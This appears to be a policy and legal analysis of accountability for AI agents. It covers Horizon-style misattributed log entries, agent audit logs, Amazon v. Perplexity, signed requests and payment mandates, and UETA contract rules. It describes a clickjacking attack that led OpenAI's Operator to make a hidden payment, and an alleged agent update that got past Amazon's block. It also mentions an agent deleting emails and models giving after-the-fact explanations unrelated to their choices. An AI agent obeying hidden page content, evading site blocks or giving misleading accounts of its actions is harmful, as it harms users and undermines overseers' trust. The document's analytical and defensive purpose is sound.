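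Monitoring carries over fairly well from bots to AI agents, so it is unfortunate that GSA gave it up. The 2023 guide suggests recording how long an unattended bot should run, how often, and how many files it normally reads and writes. An agent's figures would vary more, so an unusual number would be weaker evidence of a fault. A fixed limit, such as 50 record changes an hour without a person's approval, would still work because it applies regardless of why the agent tries to exceed it.

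Reviewing the logs weekly would be too slow for an agent that can make thousands of changes in a day. Asking the custodian to approve every step would not solve this. NIST's engineers expect people who get too many requests to click "allow" automatically, as most of Anthropic's testers did. An automatic check seems more promising if it passes suspicious entries to a person, who would need access to the logs.

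GSA's experience is most directly useful for retiring agents. NIST points out that many agents exist only briefly while their credentials often last much longer, and it recommends credentials that expire along with the agent. Access then ends unless someone renews it. GSA instead relied on people to remember to remove access, and they missed the deadline for 55 of 56 custodians.

AI agents also make forgotten access more dangerous. At GSA, it was a risk mainly if a person chose to misuse it. NIST's engineers warn that an agent may come across abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access than it should have. An agent running under the login of one of those 13 developers would not need to find any, because it would start with access to the retired bots' systems.

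An AI agent's named owner is still worth having, but can answer for less than the developer of a script, who can explain every step it took. The owner can explain why the agent had access to a system, what its instructions were and whether anyone was checking its work, but often not why it chose a particular action. It would be unfair to hold the owner responsible for those choices without also providing the logs, the time to read them and the authority to switch the agent off. GSA's custodians did not have even the logs.

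## Log entries under the wrong person's name: the Post Office Horizon system

GSA's auditors reported no case in which a custodian took the blame for a bot's mistake. British courts, however, convicted hundreds of local post office operators because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Horizon was ordinary software, not an AI, and faults in it caused many of the false shortfalls. The case is relevant to agents because the supplier's staff could also add entries to a branch's accounts, and those entries looked like the operator's own.

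### How Horizon recorded a branch's money

The Post Office introduced Horizon across its branches in 2000. Fujitsu supplied and operated the system. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court's ruling in Bates v Post Office, describes how the accounts worked. Horizon recorded every transaction at the counter, such as a sale of stamps or a payment towards a gas bill, and kept a running total of the cash and stock that the branch should hold. Every four or five weeks, the subpostmaster, who ran the branch under contract, counted the actual cash and stock and entered the figures, and Horizon compared them with its own.

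A subpostmaster who was less than £150 short had to put the difference into the till. For a larger shortfall, they could ask the Post Office for time to pay. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and its chief architect told the court that this was deliberate. Subpostmasters could phone a helpline, but Horizon did not record the dispute. The branch also could not trade in the next period until the subpostmaster had completed the statement, so a completed statement was poor evidence that they agreed with it. Fraser said that nobody could criticise subpostmasters for accepting an entry if they had no choice.

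They also had little chance of finding out what had gone wrong. They could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60. The only record of which keys someone had pressed was in audit data held by Fujitsu. Even the Post Office had to request that data, and Fujitsu had a scale of charges for providing it.

### Entries inserted by Fujitsu's staff

A specialist support team at Fujitsu could change live branch data. The team's head first told the court in a written statement that the team could not insert entries at a branch's counter. He said that contrary evidence from Richard Roll, who had left the team in 2004, was misleading. He later corrected the statement. Before the trial, the two sides also disputed whether a subpostmaster could recognise an inserted entry by its counter number, which would be above 32. By the time Fujitsu's witnesses testified, they had accepted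 Roll's account, and the chief architect confirmed that such an entry would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

Fraser found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. The Post Office could insert transactions too, but only if someone was physically in the branch. Seventeen years after Horizon's introduction, it was still an open question whether staff at either company could carry out transactions under another user's ID. *Database Security in Horizon Online Version 1 Report for April 2017*, now among the evidence of the public inquiry into the scandal, set out to explore it.

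Fujitsu's records of its own staff's access were much worse than its records of the branches. It kept no logs of its most powerful users before 2009. From then until July 2015, it recorded only when those users logged on and off, and the experts on both sides agreed that even the later logs were of little use. Staff used one especially powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, about once every working day, and nobody could properly explain to the court why. The whole support team held that role for years, although Fujitsu's internal documents recorded that they were not supposed to.

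Fujitsu also had a form for documenting changes to data. Staff completed a fair number of these forms after making the change, and the person who raised a change was often also responsible for monitoring it.

Fraser found that bugs had affected branch accounts many times, and the Post Office's own expert accepted strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies. Fraser also found clear instances of Fujitsu's access affecting branch accounts, but he did not establish how many shortfalls came from inserted entries. He considered the version of Horizon in use since 2017 far more robust, so his criticisms apply mainly to earlier years.

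### Convictions and the presumption that computers work

Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, according to Mayer Brown (2025). There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. Prosecutors used shortfalls shown by Horizon as evidence that money had gone missing and that the subpostmaster was responsible. A subpostmaster who could not cover a shortfall might declare cash that was not there to open the next day. This risked a conviction for false accounting even if the shortfall had never been real.

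English law made this evidence easy to use. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a 1984 statute made a computer's records inadmissible unless someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. Parliament repealed this rule in 1999, with effect from 2000, on the Law Commission's recommendation. The Post Office had wanted the repeal, according to the Law Gazette. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly. If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working correctly.

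The burden on the defence was heavier than it sounds, because Fujitsu held most of the evidence a subpostmaster needed. Fujitsu's incident records described faults that the company did not explain to the subpostmasters affected. In 2006, an engineer noted that one of these faults "has been around for years". Computer Weekly reports that Fraser had "very grave concerns" about the truthfulness of evidence that Fujitsu employees had given in earlier cases, including prosecutions.

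The presumption also does not cover who acted. If a Fujitsu engineer inserted an entry and Horizon stored it exactly as entered, the computer was working correctly, but the entry still identified the wrong person. Likewise, an expert could certify that a company's payments software has no bugs without learning whether a clerk or an AI agent clicked Pay.

### Redress and reform by late 2026

Parliament quashed the convictions through a special Act that took effect on 24 May 2024. The benefits department separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters and had not finished reviewing those cases by July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

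The public inquiry published the first volume of its report, on the human impact and compensation, in July 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a public dashboard of the inquiry's recommendations, which officials last updated on 13 October 2026. Taxpayers have been repaying subpostmasters, some of whom are still waiting for money. The Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that in June a parliamentary committee urged ministers to clear the remaining claims in one compensation scheme by the end of the year and told Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately".

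Reform of the presumption has moved slowly. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence between January and April 2025, and in September 2026 it was still promising on its page a response "in due course". BCS, the professional body for computing, has called the presumption "increasingly unfit", according to Computer Weekly. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project, proposes shifting the burden of proof to the prosecution and dividing software into three tiers, so that courts would scrutinise complex probabilistic systems more closely than regulated devices that follow fixed rules. The tiers would meet much of the ministry's main concern, which is practical, because courts rely on computer evidence in huge numbers of routine cases, such as driving offences.

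The ministry wants any reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures, such as emails and text messages between people. Agents do not fit this division well. If an agent writes an email and sends it from an employee's account, software has generated every word, but the email would look to a court like an ordinary message from the employee. A better rule would exempt emails and text messages only when nobody seriously disputes who sent them.

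### An agent in a user's session

An agent that uses its user's login shares the user's session, so the application's log records only the account. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity ambiguity.

They demonstrated the problem using OpenAI's Operator. They built a web page with a button labelled "Enter the blog" and lined it up with a hidden form that made a simulated payment on another site. They then asked Operator to enter the blog and summarise the latest post. Operator clicked the button, and the payment went through under the user's login without any request for confirmation. The click was indistinguishable from a real user's in later logs. OpenAI has since added mitigations against the trick, but these do not necessarily give applications a way to identify an agent.

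An investigator of such a payment would need both the application's log, which would show a payment by the user, and the agent's log, which would show a click on "Enter the blog". Either record would be misleading without the other, even though both are accurate.

The comparison with Horizon is limited because subpostmasters did not know that Fujitsu could alter their accounts, whereas people who use agents have normally started them and can say so. But "the agent did it" sounds like an excuse, and without a better record, an employer cannot tell whether a clerk who says it is honest. Jones and colleagues recommend attaching a cryptographic tag to each of an agent's actions so that other systems can verify where the action came from. NIST's engineers advise giving the agent its own account, which would also put the right name on the entry but would not explain the action. Both remedies are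 easier to apply inside a company than on outside websites, where Amazon and Perplexity are in dispute over identifying agents.

### What a useful log entry contains

In the invoice example, the payments system would record the agent's forged-invoice payment in a line like this one, which is invented:

`3 Dec 2026, 14:07:21 | user: clerk2 | payment 5512 created | $14,800`

The same entry would be far more useful with six additional fields:

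| Added field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Deployer | Accounts department, in a session opened by clerk2 |
| Agent and version | InvoiceAgent 3.1, using the model version of 14 November |
| Instruction | "Pay every invoice in this folder and clear any warnings" (14:02:10) |
| Screen seen | Screenshot 41, with the dialog "This account number differs from the one on file. Continue?" (14:07:12) |
| Action taken | Clicked Continue (14:07:20) |
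| Human approval | clerk2 approved "Pay $14,800 to this supplier?" (14:06:58) |

The longer entry shows that the clerk approved the payment 14 seconds before the warning appeared and never saw it, whereas the original line suggests that the clerk ignored it. The longer entry also shows that the clerk had told the agent to clear any warnings, and the clerk still has to explain that instruction. Recording the model version matters because the supplier may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates, and a test of the new one might not reproduce the mistake.

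The payments system could not fill in these fields by itself, because only the harness has the instruction and the screenshots. The two records need a shared reference, such as the payment number, or an investigator will have to match them by time. The Horizon case also suggests that nobody who can change the accounts should be able to change the log, and that anyone accused should get a copy of the log without asking the accuser's supplier.

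Some research tools already keep a fuller record. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and the desktop. It identifies a target as, for example, an enabled Send button, whereas many agents use only a position on the screen. For each run, it saves what the agent observed, what it selected, what it did and whether a later check confirmed the result. An investigator could then tell whether the agent chose the wrong button or failed to press the right one. OpenAI's Codex completed 50.0% of a set of Mac tasks with the tool, up from 41.1% without it, so keeping this kind of record need not reduce performance.

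### What Microsoft's Copilot Studio keeps

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build agents, records most of the six fields. Microsoft's documentation lists the instruction; a screenshot for each step; the type, position and time of each action; the machine and its login; the websites and applications visited; and the credentials used. It does not list the model's version. The summary covers human involvement only by counting the times the agent escalated to a person, so an investigator would have to look elsewhere for what that person saw and approved.

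The product keeps these detailed logs for seven days by default. An administrator can extend this to up to 33,554,432 minutes (nearly 64 years) or keep the logs forever. Copilot Studio stores the agent's ordinary transcript separately, with basic logs and screenshots, and this retention setting does not affect it.

Microsoft's default setting keeps logs for seven days, which may be enough to find out why last night's run crashed but is far too short for a dispute about money. Horizon's subpostmasters balanced their accounts only every four or five weeks, and their logs lasted 42 days. A supplier whose payment went to a thief might not complain until the invoice was a month overdue. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip, about nine weeks after a log kept for seven days would have been deleted.

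In its announcement of these features, Microsoft says replays and action logs show "exactly what the agent saw and did" and help customers keep "a defensible compliance trail". The first claim is broadly fair, except for anything that appeared between screenshots. The second depends on an administrator changing the default before anything goes wrong, because nobody can recover a deleted log. A company should keep the entries for payments and other serious actions at least as long as it keeps its accounting records.

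### Whether AI models can audit the logs

A company with thousands of runs a week will want software to check them. Sumyk and Kosovan had five AI auditors judge from a final screenshot whether an agent had completed its task. The auditors' accuracy depended heavily on the environment. GPT-4o agreed with the benchmark's verdict on 91% of Mac tasks and 77% of OSWorld tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on 89% of Mac tasks and 79% of OSWorld tasks. The weakest auditor, a small open model, agreed on 66% of Windows tasks. Agreement between the two strongest auditors, corrected for chance, was 0.76 on Mac tasks and 0.66 on Windows tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement.

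The auditors' confidence may be more useful than their verdicts. Each gave a probability that the task was complete, and the researchers scored it by the average squared error of these probabilities, so lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.091 on Windows tasks, where 29% of its verdicts were wrong. If each verdict was the outcome GPT-4o rated more likely, every wrong one had a squared error of at least 0.25, and the wrong verdicts alone account for at least 0.0725 of the score. That leaves little room for larger errors, so GPT-4o must have been close to fifty-fifty on most of the runs it misjudged. In that case, a company could catch many of the mistakes by sending uncertain cases to a person. It would be surprising for such an old model's confidence to be this informative, so somebody should check the result with current models before relying on it.

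These auditors judged only whether the agent had finished its task, not whether it had done any harm. They would pass an agent that paid the forged invoice, because the final screen would show the completed payment the clerk had asked for. To catch the problem, an auditor would need the earlier screenshot with the warning. Sumyk and Kosovan recommend giving auditors structured logs and intermediate steps where the final screen is not enough.

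### Privacy, volume and the model's own explanations

Screenshots capture everything on the screen, which in a hospital or a payroll office includes information that few people should see. Copilot Studio lets administrators leave screenshots out of the detailed logs, but the remaining entries consist partly of the screen positions of clicks, which are hard to interpret without the picture. It would be better to keep screenshots only for steps that pay, send, delete or sign something, restrict who can open them, and log each viewing. The agent's written reasoning needs similar protection, since Jones and colleagues warn that it can contain file names and guesses about the user.

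Storage is a weaker objection. If an agent pays 200 invoices a day and saves 30 screenshots per invoice, at 300 kilobytes each, it produces about 400 gigabytes over 220 working days, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Microsoft counts these logs towards a customer's storage capacity, so keeping them there may cost more than a hard drive. Reviewing them is a larger problem, because no employee will look through 6,000 screenshots a day. But a company mostly needs to find the 30 for a particular invoice after a complaint, and can leave routine checks to automatic review and sampling.

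The most serious objection concerns the model's explanations. Copilot Studio's transcript includes the model's reasoning messages beside its actions, and a busy investigator may read the messages first. But a model can generate a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice, much as the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails readily produced a confession when asked about its instruction.

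Horizon's records had a similar weakness. When Fujitsu's engineers closed an incident, they assigned it a code for the cause. Fraser found that they sometimes chose "user error" even when the Post Office's own auditors had ruled it out. He rejected statistics based on those codes but relied heavily on the notes the engineers wrote while working on the problem.

An investigator can treat a model's explanations in much the same way. A message the model wrote before a click deserves more weight than its answer to a later question, because there was no outcome yet to explain. The log should still label the message as the model's explanation and keep it separate from the screenshot and the action, so that a reader can check a claim such as "the account number matches" against the screenshot.

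## An AI shopper in a customer's account: Amazon v. Perplexity

A company can decide what its own staff's agents record, but an online shop has little control over an agent that uses a customer's login. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop inside a customer's Amazon account. The customer had given the agent permission but Amazon had refused it, so the courts had to decide whether the customer's permission was enough.

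### What Comet does and why Amazon objected

Comet works like any other browser until the user gives a task to its agent, which Perplexity calls the Assistant. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests Amazon's pages from there. Perplexity says it stores Amazon passwords only on the user's device (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

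PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises Amazon's complaint. According to the complaint, Amazon told Perplexity that agents had to act transparently in its store and that Comet was not allowed there. On 19 August 2025, Amazon set up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got past it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, and on 31 October it sent a formal demand to stop. In that letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet identified itself as Google Chrome, and accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" its attempts to recognise the agent.

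The Chrome label is weaker evidence of deceit than it sounds. Comet is built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and other Chromium browsers also identify themselves as Chrome so that websites display properly. Compatibility is a much less plausible explanation for an update that gets around a barrier within a day. These allegations have not yet gone to trial.

Amazon argues that a service that buys things for customers should "operate openly" and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity compares its agent to a person the customer has hired. Payments Dive quotes Perplexity as complaining that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". In court, Perplexity argued more narrowly that only its users had accessed Amazon's servers.

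Neither comparison fits well. A delivery app deals with the restaurant in its own name, whereas Comet uses an account Amazon has already agreed to give the customer. A hired assistant works for one household and can be prosecuted for stealing from it. Perplexity supplies the same assistant to everyone who installs its browser, so one fault could affect many accounts at once.

### The injunction and the appeal

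Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. A company that sues under it must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction that temporarily barred Comet from customers' accounts. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the judge relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures. In that case, an appeals court held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had given permission. Chesney found that Comet also had users' permission but not Amazon's, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026).

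Chesney refused to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the order turned out to be wrong. Perplexity appealed the next day, and PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, suspended the injunction during the appeal.

At the June hearing, the judges were openly unsure how to describe what the agent did. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers, according to a news report on Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

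On 4 August, the panel threw out the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains the reasoning. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or an organisation, and the judges considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so only Perplexity or the user could have accessed Amazon's servers. The judges held that Perplexity did not enter the servers just by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions, so the user was the one who had access. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

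Calling the Assistant a tool does little to settle who was responsible, because both the customer, who chose the goal, and Perplexity, whose servers determined the steps, were using it. The deciding fact was that the requests to Amazon came from the customer's computer. If a developer runs the browser on its own servers, as OpenAI did with Operator, a court could reach the opposite result for the same purchase, even with the same customer's permission. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that a provider that does too much for its users may cross "some undefined and currently invisible line" and become the legally relevant actor.

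The judges kept the ruling narrow, leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the Assistant does, including under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. The ruling therefore does not determine who pays if the Assistant buys the wrong thing. Electronic-transaction law governs whether the Assistant's click on "Place your order" forms a contract.

The judges also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind the customer, so the ruling that helped Perplexity leaves its users more exposed. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against those users. Amazon would probably not want to sue its own customers, but it could close their accounts. A customer could then lose an account because Perplexity chose to get around the August barrier, even if the customer had never heard of it.

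### The position in December 2026

*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling on 10 September. The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon means the claim that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, proving that claim false would undermine the ruling's factual basis. News outlets had reported no decision on the new complaint by early December.

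Amazon has also started blocking Muse, an assistant Meta launched in September. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that continued access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's conditions. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

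### What a website can see of an agent

A website has to infer who or what sent each request it receives. A request normally includes a line of text, called the user agent string, that names the browser, but the sender can write anything there. According to Amazon, Comet's user agent string named Chrome.

A request's network address also helps a site recognise agents that run in data centres, because few people shop from there, but it does not help with Comet, whose requests come from the customer's own home or office.

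A site can learn more from how a visitor behaves. A person's pointer wanders across the page, while an agent's may jump straight to the centre of a button. An agent may also pause for about the same time before each click while a server interprets the latest screenshot. But people who use voice control or navigate by keyboard can produce odd patterns too, so a site that blocks unusual behaviour may lock out disabled customers. A developer can also make an agent look more human by adding random movements and delays.

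Many sites test whether visitors are human, for example by asking them to pick out the traffic lights in a set of pictures. Current models can solve many of these tests, and an agent that gets stuck can hand the test to its user. If the user passes it, that shows only that a person was present for a few seconds, possibly long before the agent clicked Buy.

None of these signals is conclusive, but a large site can combine them. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, but it showed Muse's users the warning, so it must have recognised the agent some other way. Amazon argued in its complaint that filtering out Comet's traffic had required new detection systems, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. A small shop could hardly afford to build such systems for every new agent.

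### Signed requests

Cryptographic signatures would let an agent identify itself in a way that others cannot easily fake. The developer creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a known address on its website. Before requesting a page, the agent's software uses the private key to sign details such as the name of the shop's site, the time and an expiry time a few minutes later. The request includes the signature and the public key's location. The shop fetches that key and uses it to check the signature. An impostor could copy the developer's name but could not produce a valid signature, and the expiry time limits how long a stolen one would work.

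One version of this is Web Bot Auth. OpenAI adopted such signatures in 2025 for its ChatGPT agent, which ran on OpenAI's servers, where the private key is fairly safe. Signing is harder for Comet, because if Perplexity put one private key in every copy of the browser, somebody would soon extract it. Perplexity's servers could instead sign each request or give each installation its own short-lived key.

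Comet's user and its agent also share one session, so the browser would have to sign only the agent's requests. Amazon could then tell from its log whether the agent or the customer made a purchase, which would help both Amazon and the customer in a dispute. The signature would still not show what the customer had asked for. Signing is also voluntary, so an unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent whose developer wants it to pass as one.

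### One purchase under a signed mandate

Payment protocols try to record what the customer wanted. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which a customer signs a mandate, a tamper-evident statement of what an agent may buy. Suppose a customer asks an agent for an electric coffee grinder that costs at most $120 and arrives by Friday, and then goes to work. In AP2's original design, the purchase would go roughly like this:

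1. The agent drafts an intent mandate containing the product, the price limit and the deadline. The customer reads it on her phone and signs it with a key stored there, which she unlocks with her fingerprint.
2. The agent finds a grinder for $104, including delivery. The shop signs a cart that lists the product, the price and the terms, which commits it to that offer.
3. If the customer were available, she would check the cart and sign it too, creating a cart mandate. Since she is at work, the agent relies on the intent mandate. A shop that finds it too vague can ask her to confirm.
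4. The bank and the card network receive a payment mandate, which tells them that an agent was involved and that the customer was absent. They can approve the payment, refuse it or ask her for further proof.

The signed records would be very useful in some disputes and nearly useless in others.

| Dispute | What the records establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The customer denies asking for a grinder | Her key signed the request | Whether someone else used her phone |
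| The agent spends $140 | Her limit was $120 | Whether the developer, the shop or the bank bears the loss |
| The shop charges $124 for the $104 grinder | The shop signed an offer at $104 | Very little |
| A hand-cranked grinder arrives, because the agent's draft left out "electric" | The purchase met every condition she signed | Whether the agent's omission or her careless reading is to blame |

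The last kind of dispute is likely to be the most common, because software can enforce a price limit far more easily than it can check whether a product is what the customer had in mind. Resolving it would require the original conversation, which the agent's developer holds. The signature shows only that the customer approved the text, and if people read mandates as carelessly as Anthropic's testers read approval prompts, many will sign drafts that contain mistakes.

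A mandate would not have prevented Amazon's lawsuit either. It proves that the customer gave permission, and Amazon already assumes that in its case. It also works only if the shop supports the protocol. When an agent clicks through an ordinary checkout and uses a saved card, nobody signs a mandate, and the bank sees a normal purchase by the customer.

### The case against compulsory identification

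An agent that must identify itself is easy to block. In August 2025, Amazon updated the file that lists which pages automated visitors may load, restricting software from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta by name. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* notes that Amazon was meanwhile developing its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and testing a "Buy For Me" feature that purchases products from other companies' websites. By Amazon's own standard, those companies should be able to refuse purchases made through the feature.

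Amazon has a commercial reason to keep rivals out. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS, and an agent that goes straight to the requested product may ignore the adverts. Its security concerns can still be sincere. Someone who has stolen a customer's password can look much like an undeclared agent, and a shop that can't tell them apart will either miss thefts or block honest customers.

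Shops could also charge agents more. A shop might infer from an agent's name that its users rarely compare prices, and the spending limit in a mandate could be even more valuable to it. A shop that sees the $120 limit before making an offer has little reason to charge only $104. The limit should therefore stay hidden until the shop has signed its price, and the bank or another party should check that the price is within the limit.

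In *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warn that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. Their brief concerns liability for automated tools, but requiring those tools to identify themselves could cause a similar problem. A researcher whose software identifies itself cannot easily find out whether a shop charges some visitors more.

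Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and to leave when told to. A legislature could require agents to identify themselves without letting shops, or at least the largest ones, exclude them at will. Agents would sign their requests when they log in or pay. The shop could slow down or block an agent that misbehaved, but could not refuse one merely for competing with the shop's own assistant or skipping adverts. Regulators would have to determine why a shop had blocked an agent, which would be difficult because the shop can nearly always cite security. But without such protection, developers who identify their agents risk losing access that they might have kept by hiding them.

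## Electronic signature law when software clicks "I agree"

When Perplexity's Assistant clicks "Place your order" on Amazon, the customer has almost certainly made a contract, even if she never saw the page. US legislators created this rule around 2000, with websites and automatic stock orders in mind, by treating a program as its user's tool. The rule usually settles whether a contract exists, but it helps less when the program orders the wrong thing.

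### Where the statutes find intent

The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. A model statute has no force until a state enacts it, and the law firm Proskauer reports that every state except New York has enacted this one. The drafters wanted to stop courts from rejecting contracts merely because they were electronic, and they left the ordinary rules of contract unchanged.

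Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a program "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without review or action by an individual. Both a computer-use agent and a shop's automatic checkout fit that definition, so when the agent buys through the checkout, both parties are using electronic agents. If the user approves a particular order first, the program is arguably no longer acting without an individual's review, and the order is the user's own.

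The rules on signatures are harder to apply to software. Section 2 requires a person who acts "with the intent to sign", and the drafters give clicking "I agree" on a website as an example. Software has no such intent, but section 9 attributes a record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". In their official comments, the drafters explain that a person's acts include those of an electronic agent. They describe three purchase orders that carry a buyer's name. The buyer types the name on the first, an authorised employee types it on the second, and the buyer's computer adds it to the third when stock runs low. All three bind the buyer, and nobody can attribute the third to the computer.

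Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The drafters' comment explains that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". So the user supplies the intent by using the program, and the click only carries it out.

Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Under the U.S. Code's *General rule of validity* (2010), a court may not reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN's definition of an electronic agent, also in the U.S. Code, requires that nobody review the action "at the time", so an instruction given that morning does not count as review. States that have enacted UETA may apply UETA instead. New York's statute does not mention electronic agents, so the federal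 clause matters most there.

Congress did not define when a program's action is attributable to someone. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, notes in its newsletter that a Senate report left this to existing common law. The omission caused little trouble while programs did what their owners specified, as when a manager sets a computer to order 500 bolts whenever stock falls below 200.

At that time, the same business usually made the decisions about both "programming and use". With an AI agent, a developer programs it and a customer uses it, and Proskauer notes that their interests can differ. A developer might, for example, train its agent to favour shops that pay the developer. UETA's drafters foresaw programs able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", but left courts to decide how the definition should apply to them.

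### An order for 100 boxes instead of 10

Suppose a homeowner tells her AI agent to buy 10 boxes of floor tiles at $30 each from an online shop. The agent enters 100. The shop's next page reads "100 boxes, $3,000. Place order?" and the agent clicks the button. The shop charges her card and ships the tiles.

The shop has a good case under sections 9 and 14 that she is bound. She chose the agent and sent it to buy tiles, and the shop could not know that she wanted fewer. Her best option under UETA appears to be section 10, which lets an individual cancel some mistaken orders.

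Paragraph 2 of that section covers an "error made by the individual" while using someone else's electronic agent, such as a shop's automatic checkout. It applies only if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also notify the seller promptly, return the goods as the seller reasonably instructs, and not have benefited from them. If the homeowner tiles her kitchen with ten of the boxes before she notices the error, she loses the right to cancel.

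The UETA comments limit paragraph 2 to "human error", such as a person typing 100 into a shop's website when she means 10, and leave a program's errors to the other paragraphs. In the tile order, the homeowner asked for the right number and her own agent got it wrong. The comments discuss a similar case, in which a buyer's own computer turns an order for 100 widgets into one for 1,000. They call this a "change" rather than an "error", and paragraph 2 covers only errors.

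The homeowner could reply that if the agent's click is legally her act, its mistake should be hers too. The argument is appealing because she would otherwise bear the consequences of the click without the protection she would have had if she had clicked herself. But section 9 attributes records and signatures to her, and her responsibility for a wrong number typed by software does not make it a human error. A judge could still accept her argument, since official comments do not bind courts, but would have to depart from the drafters' explanation.

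Some commentators are much more optimistic. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood imagine a shopping bot that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They read section 10 as letting the customer reverse a purchase if the bot gave her no way to prevent or correct the error. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* gives a similar reading and adds that the right exists "even if the user made the error". This is incorrect, because the right exists only if the user made the error.

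Stern and Greenwood may be treating the bot as "the electronic agent of another person" because a company supplies it. But the other person in section 10 is whoever receives the mistaken order and takes back the goods, normally the shop. If the bot's supplier is also the seller, the customer is dealing with another person's electronic agent, but the bot made the mistake, not the customer. Proskauer is more cautious, suggesting only that section 10 may be relevant to misunderstood instructions, and expects many disputes to depend on the contract and the general law of mistake.

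| What went wrong | Can the buyer cancel under the standard wording of section 10(2)? |
|---|---|
| She types 100 on the shop's site, which has no confirmation page | Yes, if she meets the other conditions |
| She types 100, and a confirmation page shows her the number | No |
| She tells her own agent 100 when she means 10 | Doubtful, because she made the error in dealing with her own agent |
| Her agent turns 10 into 100 | Probably not |
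| The shop's chatbot turns 10 into 100 | Probably not, but she can argue under ordinary contract law that she never agreed to 100 |

The answer could depend on the state. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record* keeps the standard wording. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* leaves out "by the individual" and covers an error "made in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". Those words fit an AI agent's mistake fairly well, such as entering the wrong quantity on a shop's website. This gives a homeowner in Nevada an argument that one in Massachusetts lacks. However, Nevada's legislature may have meant only to tidy the sentence, and its courts could still follow the official comments.

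### A confirmation page that no person sees

Even in Nevada, the homeowner would have to show that the shop gave no opportunity to correct the order. The shop displayed the quantity and price and waited for a click, but only software received the page.

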